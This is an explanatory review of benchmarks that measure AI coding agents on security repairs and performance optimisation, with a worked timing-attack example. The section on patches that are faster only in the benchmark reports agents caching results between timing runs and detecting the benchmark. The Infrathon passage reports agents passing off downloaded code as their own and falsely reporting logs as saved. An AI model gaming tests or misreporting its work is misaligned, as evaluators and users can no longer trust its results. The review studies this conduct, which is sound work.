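*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates. The researchers had language models write 353 small programs in six languages, each with several hidden flaws. The best configuration, GLM-5.3 with an agent program called Terminus-2, fully repaired 28.3% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, also with Terminus-2, fully repaired 26.1%.

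SecProbe counts a repair only if the program passes every functional and security test, so one missed flaw is a complete failure. The programs contain 3.6 flaws on average. If an agent had a 73% chance of fixing each flaw, independently of the others, its chance of fixing four would be:

```text
0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.28
```

The partial scores also suggest that agents did much better than 28% on individual flaws. Programs averaged 44.5 out of 100 before the agents worked on them and between 51 and 76 afterwards, depending on the configuration. The strict score is still relevant to anyone defending a program, because they need all the flaws fixed.

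### Moving a known fix to another version

Agents also struggle when the correct fix already exists. Projects often maintain several versions of their software at once, and a security fix for the newest version may not fit the older ones. Adapting it is called backporting. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting*, assembled 1,234 examples and tested five tools, using 634 of the examples to see how performance changes with difficulty. The best tool, PortGPT, lets a model look through the code and revise its patch:

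| What the older version needs | PortGPT's success rate |
|---|---|
| The same patch | 85.2% |
| The same patch in a different place | 74.4% |
| Different names or syntax | 49.4% |
| Different logic or structure | 24.0% |

In one of the hardest cases, a Linux kernel patch had to pass a new value through a chain of four functions. PortGPT changed two places in a header file but left out all eight changes in the code that used them.

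These rates probably understate what current agents can do. PortGPT ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the scoring could reject a good patch because it was built differently from the developers' version. Yang and colleagues had working attacks and tests for 45 of the examples. Twelve of these needed different logic or structure. PortGPT's patch matched the developers' exactly in only 2 of the 12, but it blocked the attack and passed the tests in 6. Across all 45, PortGPT succeeded on 36, while SWE-agent, a general coding agent also running on GPT-4o, succeeded on 17. SWE-agent could not run the code, and coding agents usually find their mistakes by running it.

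The steep fall across the table is more likely than the percentages to hold for newer models. The fall fits PatchBench's evidence that flaws are harder to fix when the cause and its effects are spread across a program.

### Why the scores range from 28% to 97%

The benchmarks differ in what they tell the agent and in what they count as a fix:

| Benchmark | What the agent gets | What counts as a pass | Best score |
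|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | Crash report and proof of concept | The original attack fails | 97.3% |
| PatchBench | Crash report and proof of concept | Attack variants fail, and outputs match the reference version | 59.2% |
| CWE-bench | Description of the threats | Hidden attacks fail, and existing features work | 67.1% |
| SecProbe | Description of the software | Every test passes, for several flaws at once | 28.3% |

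The drop from about 97% to 59% on PatchBench comes entirely from the stricter checks, because both figures describe the same patches. The gap between PatchBench and SecProbe probably comes mostly from the number of flaws and the all-or-nothing scoring. Both tests used GPT-5.6 Sol, so a weaker model can't explain the gap, although the agent programs were different.

Agents did better on CWE-bench than on PatchBench, even though they got less help. CWE-bench tested newer models and didn't select flaws for having a distant cause. Its checks may also be easier to pass. PatchBench compares the program's output with the reference version's on many generated inputs. Without this comparison, Codex's score would rise by 8.5 points to 67.7%, about the same as the best score on CWE-bench. Nobody has run the same agents under both sets of rules, so how much each difference matters is unknown.

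### Tests that reject good fixes

A test can also be too strict. In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, Gatti Pinheiro (2026) gave five models 20 recent vulnerabilities in Python projects to fix. Many of the official fixes came without tests, so he had Claude Sonnet write tests from the security advisory, the old code and the fix. He then confirmed that each test failed on the old code and passed on the official fix.

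This procedure doesn't show whether a test accepts other good fixes, and five of the tests rejected them. Correcting those tests raised each model's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points. The order of the models stayed the same, but some differences between OpenAI's models and Poolside's became statistically significant.

The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 50% of its runs after the correction. It had a limit of 20 steps and no shell, and at least 16 of its 30 failures were runs in which it never edited the code, rather than wrong patches. A run without a patch wastes money but doesn't give anyone false confidence. GPT-5.4-mini made a more dangerous mistake in JupyterHub, which runs shared coding notebooks. The program had two exemptions from its protection against forged requests. The model removed the harmless one and left the vulnerable one, and its patch passed all the project's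 existing tests.

Running the tests can also cause false failures. In Fiber, a Go web framework, an agent fixed the flaw correctly and updated a test in the same file that the maintainers had changed. When Le and colleagues' software tried to add the maintainers' test, the two sets of changes conflicted, and the software recorded the fix as a failure. Conflicts like this affected up to about a third of the bugs in one full run, until the researchers began restoring the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests.

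Overly strict tests are therefore a problem, but they probably don't explain PatchBench's result. Correcting Gatti Pinheiro's tests moved scores by at most 7 points, while PatchBench's stricter checks lowered Codex's score by 38 points. The manual review also found no good patches among those that failed only the output comparison.

### Finding bad patches before anyone knows the right fix

There is now little reason to treat a proof-of-concept exploit that no longer works after a patch as evidence of a complete fix. It is still disputed whether automatic checks can find bad patches before anyone has written a correct one.

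PatchBench can't be used to check a fix for a new flaw, because it needs a correctly fixed version of the program to compare outputs against. Shen and colleagues suggest that a team could instead compare the patched program with the vulnerable one on benign inputs, which would catch patches that delete a feature. But this comparison treats the old behaviour as correct, so in mruby it could reject the developers' own fix for changing the wrong results that the faulty compiler produced. P2Patch tests a patch by attacking the patched program, so it needs no reference fix, but some patches it accepted still failed to block known exploits.

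With well-designed hidden tests, fairly few bad patches get through. The figure was 7.1% for Codex on PatchBench, and an expert judged 8 of 100 passing SecProbe patches incomplete. The study of human-written security patches, cited by Li and colleagues, found that about 7% failed to fully fix their target. The three figures are similar, but they come from different software and review methods. The tests in both agent benchmarks depended on information that a team repairing a new flaw would not have. PatchBench's researchers used a reference patch to sort the fuzzed inputs, and language models wrote SecProbe's tests from the same plan used to create its flaws.

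A direct test would have current agents and developers who know the code each write fixes for the same random sample of newly reported vulnerabilities. A separate team, without access to any official fix, would build the automatic checks. Experts would then judge each passing patch without knowing who wrote it. If the agents' passing patches were wrong no more often than the developers', it would be hard to justify expert review for the agents' patches alone. If about a fifth of the agents' passing patches were still wrong, as in Team Atlanta's review, the case for expert review would be strong. The answer may well differ between memory errors, where software can generate hundreds of attacks, and authorisation flaws, where someone must first specify who should have access.

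## Do agents make software faster, and do the scores show it?

Checking a speed-up looks easier than checking a security fix, because anyone can run the old and new code and compare the times. When agents can time the slow workload themselves, they now usually make it faster. It is much less clear how they compare with human experts. On one leaderboard in April 2026, the best agent scored 0.23 against 1.0 for the experts, but on a typical task in the same benchmark, several agents' code ran about as fast as the expert's.

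### Profile, edit, test, time again

To speed up a program, an engineer first finds out which parts take the most time. A sampling profiler interrupts the program many times a second and records which function is running. Functions that appear in a large share of the samples make up the hot path, and speeding up anything else makes little difference. If a function takes 5% of the running time, removing it makes the program only about 1.05 times faster.

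Agents often do this badly. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, found that they skip profiling or use Python's built-in profiler, which can't see inside code written in C. They also tend to stop at the first gain and run too few tests. PerfAgent puts an existing agent inside a loop that addresses all three problems:

```text
1  Profile the workload and give the agent a summary of the hot path.
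2  The agent edits the code and submits a patch.
3  Rebuild the project and run the tests that the edit could affect.
   If anything fails, return the errors to the agent.
4  Otherwise time the workload, profile it again and go back to step 2.
5  After up to five submissions, keep the fastest patch that passed.
```

One of the tasks came from NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays. The slow function replaces text in every element of an array:

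| Submission | What the agent changed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Added a shortcut in C for calls with single-value arguments | 1.40× |
| 2 | Skipped a conversion step in Python | 2.36× |
| 3 | Wrote a new C routine for this operation | 5.56× |
| 4 | Removed a repeated check of each string's length | 5.87× |
| 5 | Tried a further change | 5.85× |

After the second submission, the profile still showed that creating a small object for each element took a lot of time. No edit to the Python code could avoid that, so the agent wrote the C routine. PerfAgent kept the fourth patch, while an agent without the loop stopped at its first shortcut.

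Deng and colleagues tested PerfAgent with GPT-5.1 on the benchmark GSO and on 100 tasks from another, SWE-fficiency. They counted a task as solved if the patch was correct and reached at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up, and they excluded patches that a detector flagged as cheating:

| What the agent received after each submission | GSO | SWE-fficiency, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (OpenHands alone) | 19.6% | 26% |
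| Timings | 29.4% | 46% |
| Timings and test results | 20.6% | 46% |
| Timings and profiles | 34.4% | 57% |
| All three (PerfAgent) | 39.2% | 74% |

Test results helped only together with profiles, possibly because a profile leads the agent to attempt larger changes, which break more things. With about 100 tasks in each benchmark, some of the smaller differences could also be due to chance. Just telling the agent in its prompt how to profile worked much less well, at 16.7% and 44%.

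More attempts can't explain all of the improvement. The researchers also ran OpenHands five times on each task and kept the best patch according to the benchmark's own hidden tests, which a real project would not have. This reached 26.5% on GSO at roughly four times PerfAgent's cost, and 68% on SWE-fficiency at roughly twice its cost.

### Three benchmarks built from experts' speed-ups

Most scores for performance optimisation come from three benchmarks released in 2025. Each takes a past change that made an open-source project faster, gives the agent the code from before that change, and uses the original change as the reference patch.

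| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 from 10 projects | 140 from 9 projects | 498 from 9 projects |
| Source | Commits that a language model picked out as speed-ups | Pull requests that made unit tests run faster | Pull requests that mention performance and change no tests |
| Workload | Scripts from a language model, most of them hidden | The project's own unit tests | One script from the researchers, which the agent sees |
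| Score | Share of tasks with a correct patch at 95% of the expert's speed-up or better | Average reduction in running time | Agent's speed-up divided by the expert's |

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses the hidden scripts to check that a patch also works on inputs the agent hasn't seen. It averages the speed-ups across a task's scripts using the harmonic mean, which is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Suppose a patch makes one script ten times slower and another 1,000 times faster. The geometric mean of its speed-ups is 10, but the harmonic mean is about 0.2, so the patch counts as a slowdown.

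To build *SWE-Perf*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from about 102,000 pull requests and timed unit tests before and after each promising change. They ran each selected test 20 times on both versions to allow for noise, then reduced the old times by 1%, 2% and so on until the new code's advantage was no longer statistically significant. The largest reduction that left a significant advantage was the minimum gain, which had to exceed 5% for a unit test to enter the benchmark. They also tell the agent which functions to speed up.

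*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a slow script, and the agent has to find both the code to change and the tests that cover it. The researchers wrote the scripts by hand. When they had a language model write them instead, 47% of its scripts showed no significant speed-up even with the expert's patch.

The first scores were low, but agents have improved a lot since then. In May 2025 the best agent on GSO, which used Claude 4, solved under 5% of the tasks. On SWE-Perf, an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced running time by 2.26% on average, while the experts reduced it by 10.85%. By 30 April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41.2% on GSO, according to *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

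### Replaying the experts' patches on other machines

That paper, from July 2026, is an audit of all three benchmarks. Chen and colleagues ran the 740 reference patches on four types of Google Cloud machine, two with Intel processors and two with AMD, three times on each. They then checked whether each patch still met the rule that its own benchmark had used to select it:

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
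|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Ran properly in all 12 replays | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Faster than the old code in all 12 | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Typical variation between replays, in percentage points | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

SWE-Perf did worst, although its timings varied the least. Its typical speed-up is 0.03%, and the variation between replays is more than 40 times larger. That figure comes from the cautious minimum-gain calculation, so the real improvement may be somewhat larger, but nobody can tell whether an agent has matched a speed-up that is too small to detect.

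Chen and colleagues think the unit tests are a likely cause. Developers write unit tests to check correctness quickly, and the ones in SWE-Perf take 0.28 seconds on average, so they may barely exercise the slow code. The selection process may have made this worse, because picking the tests that sped up from a very large number will also pick some that sped up only by chance.

GSO is more reliable than its count of 39 valid tasks suggests. Its rule normally requires every selected script to run at least 1.2 times faster, so one script that runs only 1.19 times faster on one machine disqualifies the task. Most of its reference patches still made the code clearly faster. SWE-Perf is the benchmark to set aside, because a low score there could easily mean that there was nothing reliable to measure.

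### How one task can decide a ranking

GSO counts successes, so a correct patch with 90% of the expert's speed-up earns nothing. SWE-fficiency gives partial credit for each task and then takes a harmonic mean over all of them:

```text
s = agent's speed-up / expert's speed-up     if the patch passes the tests
s = 1 / expert's speed-up                    if it fails them or is empty
    (any s below 0.001 counts as 0.001)

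score = N / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + ... + 1/s_N)      for N tasks
```

Suppose agent A matches the expert on nine tasks and reaches a tenth of the expert's speed-up on the other one. Agent B reaches 60% of the expert's speed-up on all ten:

| | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean | Share of tasks at 0.95 or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: nine at 1.0, one at 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 90% |
| Agent B: ten at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |

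A is well ahead of B on the ordinary average and under GSO's rule, but B has the higher harmonic mean. A's harmonic mean is 10 / (9 + 10), where its one bad task adds 10 to the denominator and the other nine tasks add a total of 9.

A failed patch scores as if the agent had changed nothing, which lowers the overall score most on tasks where the expert gained the most. One expert in SWE-fficiency made a workload about 249,000 times faster. An agent that failed this task and matched the experts on the other 497 would score 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33.

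For the eight models with entries on both leaderboards, Chen and colleagues found that the worst ten tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in the SWE-fficiency score. On one task, Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 0.13% of the expert's speed-up. That task accounted for a third of the weight in the model's score, and leaving it out would raise the score from 0.225 to about 0.34.

The researchers also tried raising the floor from 0.001 to 0.5, so that a bad task could count for no more than two good ones. The table gives the scores on 30 April 2026, with ranks in brackets. The last two columns describe the same patches as the official SWE-fficiency score:

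| Model, in OpenHands | GSO | SWE-fficiency | With a floor of 0.5 | Median task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% (1) | 0.155 (3) | 0.952 (1) | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% (2) | 0.148 (4) | 0.944 (2) | 1.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% (3) | 0.225 (1) | 0.904 (3) | 0.986 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% (4) | 0.102 (7) | 0.888 (4) | 0.993 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% (5) | 0.116 (5) | 0.767 (7) | 0.858 |
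| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% (6) | 0.106 (6) | 0.818 (6) | 0.919 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% (7) | 0.157 (2) | 0.867 (5) | 0.950 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% (8) | 0.031 (8) | 0.613 (8) | 0.497 |

The two benchmarks' official rankings order 9 of the 28 pairs of models differently, and GPT-5 is seventh on one and second on the other. With the higher floor, the number of pairs ordered differently falls to 3. The tasks also affect the rankings, since 6 pairs were still ordered differently when Chen and colleagues applied GSO's success rule to both benchmarks.

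Ma and colleagues report that agents achieve less than 0.23 times the expert speed-up on average. This is correct for their formula but easy to misread, because the formula penalises failures heavily. Four of the eight models were within 2% of the expert on the median task, and GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of tasks. The penalty makes sense for someone who would let an agent change code unattended, but less so for a team that runs its tests and discards failed patches, because such a team loses only the agent's time when a patch fails.

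For each of the 450 tasks in GSO and SWE-fficiency that had a valid expert reference patch, Chen and colleagues also took the best patch from ten public submissions. The best patch beat the old code on 449 tasks and matched or beat the reference on 384. On the other 66, it typically reached 85–88% of the expert's speed-up. In about half of those 66, it used the same general kind of optimisation as the expert, so the agent often had a good idea but didn't take it far enough.

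The count of 384 is optimistic, because no single agent did this well and the best of ten timings is partly luck. But a team could get some of the benefit by running several agents and timing their patches on its own workload.

### When the agent can't see the timing tests

An agent working on SWE-fficiency has the exact script used to score it. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) instead hides the timing tests and varies their inputs. It has 102 tasks from three Python data libraries and measures memory use as well as running time. The agent gets a description of the operation to improve and can run code. A change in speed or memory counts only if it is at least twice the measurement noise.

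The agents' patches were usually correct, with 84.3% to 94.1% passing the tests, but few made a measurable difference to running time or memory use. The three models' patches had a detectable effect on running time in 14.7% to 17.6% of tasks, compared with 93.1% for the experts' patches. For peak memory, the best model's patches had an effect in 2.0% of tasks, compared with 70.6% for the experts' patches.

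GPT-5.2's patches ran faster than the old code on 86% of SWE-fficiency tasks but had a detectable effect on only 14.7% of SWE-Opt tasks. SWE-Opt's hidden tests plausibly explain much of this gap, since an agent that can't time the right workload is partly guessing. But SWE-Opt also allowed 50 steps instead of 100, used a different agent program and set a stricter threshold, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the tests.

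The average speed-up can mislead here too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 25.29× on the tasks where it had an effect, compared with 15.48× for the experts. But it had an effect on only 15 tasks, compared with 95 for the experts, and a few extreme cases account for its average. Speed-ups also depend on input size. One patch made a rolling-window calculation about 100 times faster on large inputs, but the gain was much smaller on small ones.

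All three models are from before the latest generation, so current agents would probably do better.

### Whole programs and day-long runs

Newer models have done well on complete programs. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) gave 16 agents 32 programs from supercomputing competitions and scientific applications, with eight hours for each. The agents could change algorithms, libraries and compiler settings, and could run public tests without limit. A separate program then rebuilt the final version and scored it on private inputs, which were often larger.

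The score is the share of the original running time that the agent saved:

```text
score for one task = 1 − new time / old time      (0 if incorrect or slower)

2 times faster     ->  0.50
10 times faster    ->  0.90
100 times faster   ->  0.99
```

Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 67.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 59.4%, GPT-6.1 Sol 49.2% and the weakest agent 25.5%. Of the 512 results, 472 were correct, so the agents differed mainly in how much time they saved. Sonnet made all 32 programs at least 1.25 times faster and 23 of them at least twice as fast.

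The scoring rule affects the order here as well. By geometric mean speed-up, Opus was slightly ahead of Sonnet, at 3.94× to 3.83×, even though three Opus runs counted as failures because the provider's safety system had stopped them.

Accelerate Bench is strong evidence that current agents can make real programs much faster, including on inputs the agents have never seen. It can't show how agents compare with experts, because it has no reference patches, and some starting programs had more room for improvement than others.

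Liu and colleagues also found that whether one change is worthwhile can depend on another. In QiboTN, which simulates quantum circuits, an agent delayed loading some large libraries until the program needed them. This gave a speed-up of only 1.01× by itself, but about 6.4× once another change let the program avoid those libraries altogether. An agent that tested each change separately would probably have discarded the delayed loading.

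Settings can matter just as much. The same source code for GROMACS, a molecular simulator, ran at 0.29 to 2.12 times its original speed depending on the build and runtime settings. One option more than doubled the speed with four threads but slowed the program down with one thread. A speed-up on the agent's machine may therefore disappear on a server with a different configuration.

*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents even more time. Six models worked for 12 or 24 hours on each of 25 tasks involving software that trains or runs AI models. In 135 of the 150 runs, the best score was still rising in the second half. The median late gain was about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. GPT-6 Astra led after a quarter of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 led from the halfway point, so a test a quarter as long would have had a different winner.

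Many agents stop long before they have to. On SWE-fficiency, agents that fell short of the expert typically stopped after 30 to 50 of their 100 allowed actions. Infrathon's software prompts an agent to continue if it tries to finish early. After one such prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash raised its score on a task by 24.8%.

An agent can start again several times instead of making one long run. Hu and colleagues compared one full-length run with the best of four runs a quarter as long, using two models and six tasks. The best short run did about as well as the long run on single operations but reached only 77% of its performance on complete systems.

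### Better algorithms or local shortcuts?

Agents in 2025 mostly made local changes. Shetty and colleagues found that agents often added a fast path for the input in the visible test, or changed compiler options in projects that already used good ones. Ma and colleagues found that agents tended to add caches and early exits, while experts restructured the code so that each element took less work. More than two-thirds of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited.

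In one example from pandas, a Python library for tables of data, the expert removed a slow conversion that ran on every comparison, which gave a 20.5x speed-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead added a faster code path for data with no missing values, which gave a 2.3x speed-up.

Even older models sometimes found a better algorithm. In one GSO task, o4-mini rewrote the code that reads an image file so that it read only the details it needed instead of unpacking whole frames. This made the running time grow linearly with the input size rather than quadratically. The human developer had only added a simple check.

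Later results suggest that agents now do this more often. Chen and colleagues used a language model to classify the optimisations in the 66 tasks where no public patch matched the reference. The expert improved the algorithm in 31 of them, and the best agent patch also did so in 21 of those 31. Agents followed the expert's approach less often when it involved memory, in 3 of 12 cases.

In an earlier round of Accelerate Bench with five agents, 225 of 476 final programs changed the computation or reused earlier results, a broad category that can include simple caching. Doing more work in parallel was also common, at 132 programs, while only 40 tuned the compiler or build settings.

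Infrathon has the clearest case of a new design, although it saves memory rather than time. An AI model that generates video keeps a store of intermediate results in memory, called a KV cache. The human-designed method for compressing this cache groups similar entries, then rounds the remaining differences one value at a time. Claude Opus 5.5 first applied principal component analysis, which packs most of the variation into a few numbers. It then used entropy coding, which gives common values shorter codes.

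Both are standard techniques, but together they raised the average compression from 6.82 to 19.86 times, and the videos were closer to the uncompressed originals. Agents on SWE-Opt almost never reduced memory use, but this agent worked directly on memory, had a newer model and 24 hours, and got a score after each submission.

### Patches that are faster only in the benchmark

Some patches score as faster without helping anyone who uses the software. The most common trick takes advantage of repeated timing. Evaluators average several runs to reduce noise. If a patch stores the answer during the first run, the later runs only have to look it up:

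```text
                              run 1    runs 2 to 10    average    speed-up
old code                      2 s      2 s each        2 s        1
patch that stores its answer  2 s      almost 0        0.2 s      10
```

With caching, someone who runs the calculation once still waits two seconds. But caching can be a real improvement if users often repeat the same request, so a reviewer needs to know how people use the function.

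Deng and colleagues measured how often this happens. They tested GPT-5.1 on 100 SWE-fficiency tasks using repeated timings, and 62 of its patches appeared to match the expert. Their detector flagged 18 of the 62 as cheating, 14 of which kept results or other data between runs. When they repeated the experiment but timed only the first run, 49 patches appeared to match the expert, and the detector flagged 3. Genuine matches hardly changed, from 44 to 46, so this removed most of the false speed-ups without losing real ones.

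The rate also depends on the model. Among OpenHands patches that seemed to match the expert on GSO, the detector flagged 6 of 10 from Kimi K2 and 1 of 21 from GPT-5.1. The detector relies partly on a language model's judgement, so some of these labels may be wrong.

Other patches fit the test input too closely. Ma and colleagues found some that worked only for data of the same shape or type as the timing script's. Others returned a table unchanged when they should have processed it, or replaced a shared function for every program that used it. Some agents wrote code that checked whether it was running inside the benchmark. SWE-fficiency's software now rejects such code, along with results carried over between timing runs, but Deng and colleagues found that its detector still missed caching within a single process.

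Private inputs make this kind of fitting much harder, and GSO, SWE-Opt and Accelerate Bench all use inputs that the agent hasn't seen. Liu and colleagues also tested their checks on 14 programs they had prepared for two of the tasks. All eight invalid programs failed, and all the valid ones passed. Such a test is a useful precaution, but it covers only shortcuts that the researchers thought of.

Before the private tests, Infrathon has GPT-6.1 Sol review each submission's code and reject any that breaks the task's rules. It rejected one from Claude Opus 5.5 that contained parts of the human-designed compression method, which the agent had downloaded and submitted as its own work. It also rejected a program from DeepSeek that reported its logs as saved before it had finished writing them to disk. A reviewer from outside the contest would have been better, because GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the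 six models compared and so reviewed its own submissions.

Agents can also test or optimise the wrong code by accident. On one Infrathon task, Qwen 3.8 Flash compared 20 versions of a routine, but a cache made every trial run the same one. GLM edited a function and then timed a different function with the same name. In Accelerate Bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash optimised a routine that the program never called. It discovered the mistake when it found that the compiled program was identical before and after the edit.

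## Do fixes leave the rest of the software intact?

A patch can close a security hole or speed up a program and still make something else worse, because the same code usually affects several properties. A cache saves time but uses memory. A bounds check makes a loop safer but slightly slower. The C routine that an agent wrote for NumPy made text replacement several times faster, but it would give the maintainers more C code to look after.

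A functional test suite often misses this kind of damage because it compares the program's outputs with the expected ones on chosen inputs. It usually doesn't record how much memory the program used, how long a rejected login took, or whether other people's code still works with a changed interface. Researchers often don't measure these things either. *Beyond Passing Tests* found that only 70 of 628 studies on improving AI-written code measured any quality other than the one they set out to improve.

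### A faster token check that leaks the token

Suppose a server recognises each user by a secret 16-byte token. Here are two ways to compare the secret with a token that someone has sent:

```c
/* stops at the first mismatch */
for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
    if (token[i] != guess[i]) return 0;
return 1;

/* always looks at all 16 bytes */
uint8_t diff = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
    diff |= token[i] ^ guess[i];
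return diff == 0;
```

The first version is usually faster on wrong tokens, but it has the timing leak described in the first section. Both versions give the same answer for every pair of tokens, so a test that checks only outputs can't detect the leak.

To exploit it, an attacker can try all 256 values for the first byte and keep the one with the slowest response, since the program must have gone on to check the second byte. The attacker then does the same for the second byte, and so on:

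```text
without timing    256^16 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 possible tokens
with timing       16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses at most, about 2,048 on average
```

Hobbyists used this method on Microsoft's Xbox 360. According to Free60's *Timing Attack* (2007), the console checked a 16-byte value one byte at a time, and each correct byte made the check take about 2,200 microseconds longer. Their hardware made a guess roughly every two seconds, and the attack took a little over an hour, about as long as 2,048 guesses should take at that rate.

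Most attackers would find it much harder because, over a network, they have to repeat each guess many times to average out the noise. In *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, Crosby, Riedi and Wallach (2007) found that 1,000 measurements could reveal a difference of 0.2 microseconds on a local network or 30 microseconds over the internet. At 1,000 measurements per guess, 4,096 guesses would take about four million requests.

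The differences can also be far smaller than on the Xbox. The last two rows of this table come from Mayer and Sandin (2014), in *TimeTrial*:

| Device | Extra time for each match |
|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | 2,200 microseconds per byte |
| Arduino Mega, a small hobbyist computer | 0.46 microseconds per byte |
| 2013 laptop, using C's standard comparison function | 0.0002 microseconds per 8-byte word |

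The laptop compares eight bytes at once, so the attacker has to get all eight right before the comparison time changes. There are 256^8 combinations of eight bytes, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A server could also block anyone who sends too many wrong tokens.

Mayer and Sandin concluded that remote timing attacks on ordinary comparisons were highly unlikely to work against modern hardware but feasible against small embedded devices. Network noise may not remain much of a defence, though. InfoconDB's *timeless timing attacks* describes a conference talk on an attack method that such noise doesn't affect.

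Developers still treat such leaks as vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59425* (2025) records one in vLLM, a program for running language models. The program took longer to reject an API key when more of the key's characters were correct. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-59425* rates the flaw "Important", although the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation in October 2025.

The usual fix is to examine every byte, as in the second version above. OpenVPN's developers did this, according to *Empirical Analysis of Software Vulnerabilities Causing Timing Side Channels* (2023). *Cryptography Vulnerabilities on HackerOne* (2021) recommends Python's function for this, `hmac.compare_digest`. A project could therefore scan each patch for ordinary comparisons of secrets, which would probably catch more leaks than a test that tried to measure fractions of a nanosecond.

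### Asking for one property at a time

*Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) reports an experiment on trade-offs in agents' patches. Three models, all now old, tried to fix 300 Python bugs, and 17 of the bugs were fixed by all three. The researchers then showed each model its own working patch and asked for a new version with better security, maintainability, running time or memory use.

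When asked for better security, GPT-4o produced new patches that worked for only 2 of the 17 bugs. When asked for speed, it produced 10 working patches, all of which ran faster than before but used more memory, in one case more than eight times as much.

These results are weaker evidence of trade-offs than they seem, because both have simpler explanations. The models got one attempt at each new patch and had to write it in a strict format, and many patches failed because they didn't fit the existing code. The speed prompt probably didn't cause the faster times. For one Django bug, the tests took 38.8 seconds with GPT-4o's first patch and about 14 seconds with each new patch, whether the prompt asked for speed, maintainability or lower memory use.

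The memory figures are also suspiciously similar. With the speed prompt, every working GPT-4o patch used between 168 and 223 MB, although the bugs had little in common. The way the researchers ran or measured these patches may have added a roughly fixed amount to each figure.

### Improving code without changing its behaviour

The SWE-NFI benchmark tests whether agents can improve code without changing its behaviour. To build it, Xue and colleagues collected 226,955 changes to individual files from merged pull requests in 100 popular Python projects. They scored each file before and after the change using 92 rules that a program can check. Only 6,775 changes raised the score, and 7,566 lowered it.

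The researchers filtered the improvements automatically and then reviewed 1,215 of them by hand. They removed any that changed a public interface or what the program does. The final benchmark has 188 tasks, 43 of which involve several files. Agents get the original code and a description of the improvement, but not the rules.

The rules fall into five groups, which the researchers call aspects. An agent's score for an aspect is the change in the share of its rules that the code satisfies:

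```text
improvement = (rules satisfied after − rules satisfied before) / rules in the aspect
```

On one documentation task, for example, Codex's version satisfied two more of the 19 rules, which earned 10.5 points. Claude Code's satisfied four more and earned 21.1. The table gives average scores in points:

| Aspect | Rules | Example of a rule | Codex | Claude Code | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
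| Documentation | 19 | Functions have descriptions | 6.8 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Error handling | 12 | No code that catches every error without naming a type | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Library constraints | 22 | No outdated library functions | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Coding style | 25 | Function names follow Python's convention | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Logic patterns | 14 | No more than three levels of nesting | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

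These averages include only outputs that passed a separate set of checks, which Xue and colleagues wrote for each task to test whether the code still behaved correctly. The developers' own versions passed all of these checks. Among the agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest pass rate, at 70.0% of its valid outputs. The rate for Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex was 64.8%.

A valid output here is any non-empty output that Python can parse. If invalid outputs count as failures, the success rates are about 66% and 64%. These agents failed about a third of the time, even on tasks chosen because they required no change in behaviour. Newer models may do better.

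Three of the eight configurations used the agent program mini-SWE-agent, and they passed only 4.8–11.5% of the time. One of them ran GPT-4.1, which passed 66.3% of the time in another program, Aider, so the low rates are more likely to come from mini-SWE-agent or its setup than from the models.

Agents did worst on logic patterns, which cover complicated control flow. This was the only aspect in which all eight configurations scored below the developers. This is plausible, since simplifying nested conditions requires more understanding of the code than adding descriptions does. Still, the gap between Codex's 1.3 and the developers' 1.5 is weak evidence. One logic rule is worth 7.1 points, so averages this low probably include many tasks that weren't about logic.

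Some agents also made the code's use of libraries worse. Aider averaged −1.1 points on this measure with GPT-4.1 and −0.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Review comments turned into tests

Maintainers often ask for changes to a patch that already works. One contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, wanted to let users leave certain extra fields out of the saved output. The first version did this by changing a format that other programs relied on. A reviewer pointed out that this would break those programs and suggested an optional setting instead, which the contributor added.

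He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, turned requests like this into tests. They call each request a review constraint. The process has five steps:

```text
1  A language model extracts specific requests from review comments.
2  Filters remove requests about naming, formatting or documentation,
   and any that a test could not check.
3  An agent finds another project where the request would make sense
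   and plants a bug there.
4  The agent writes one test for the bug and another for the constraint.
5  It writes two repairs, one that breaks the constraint and one that
   satisfies it.
```

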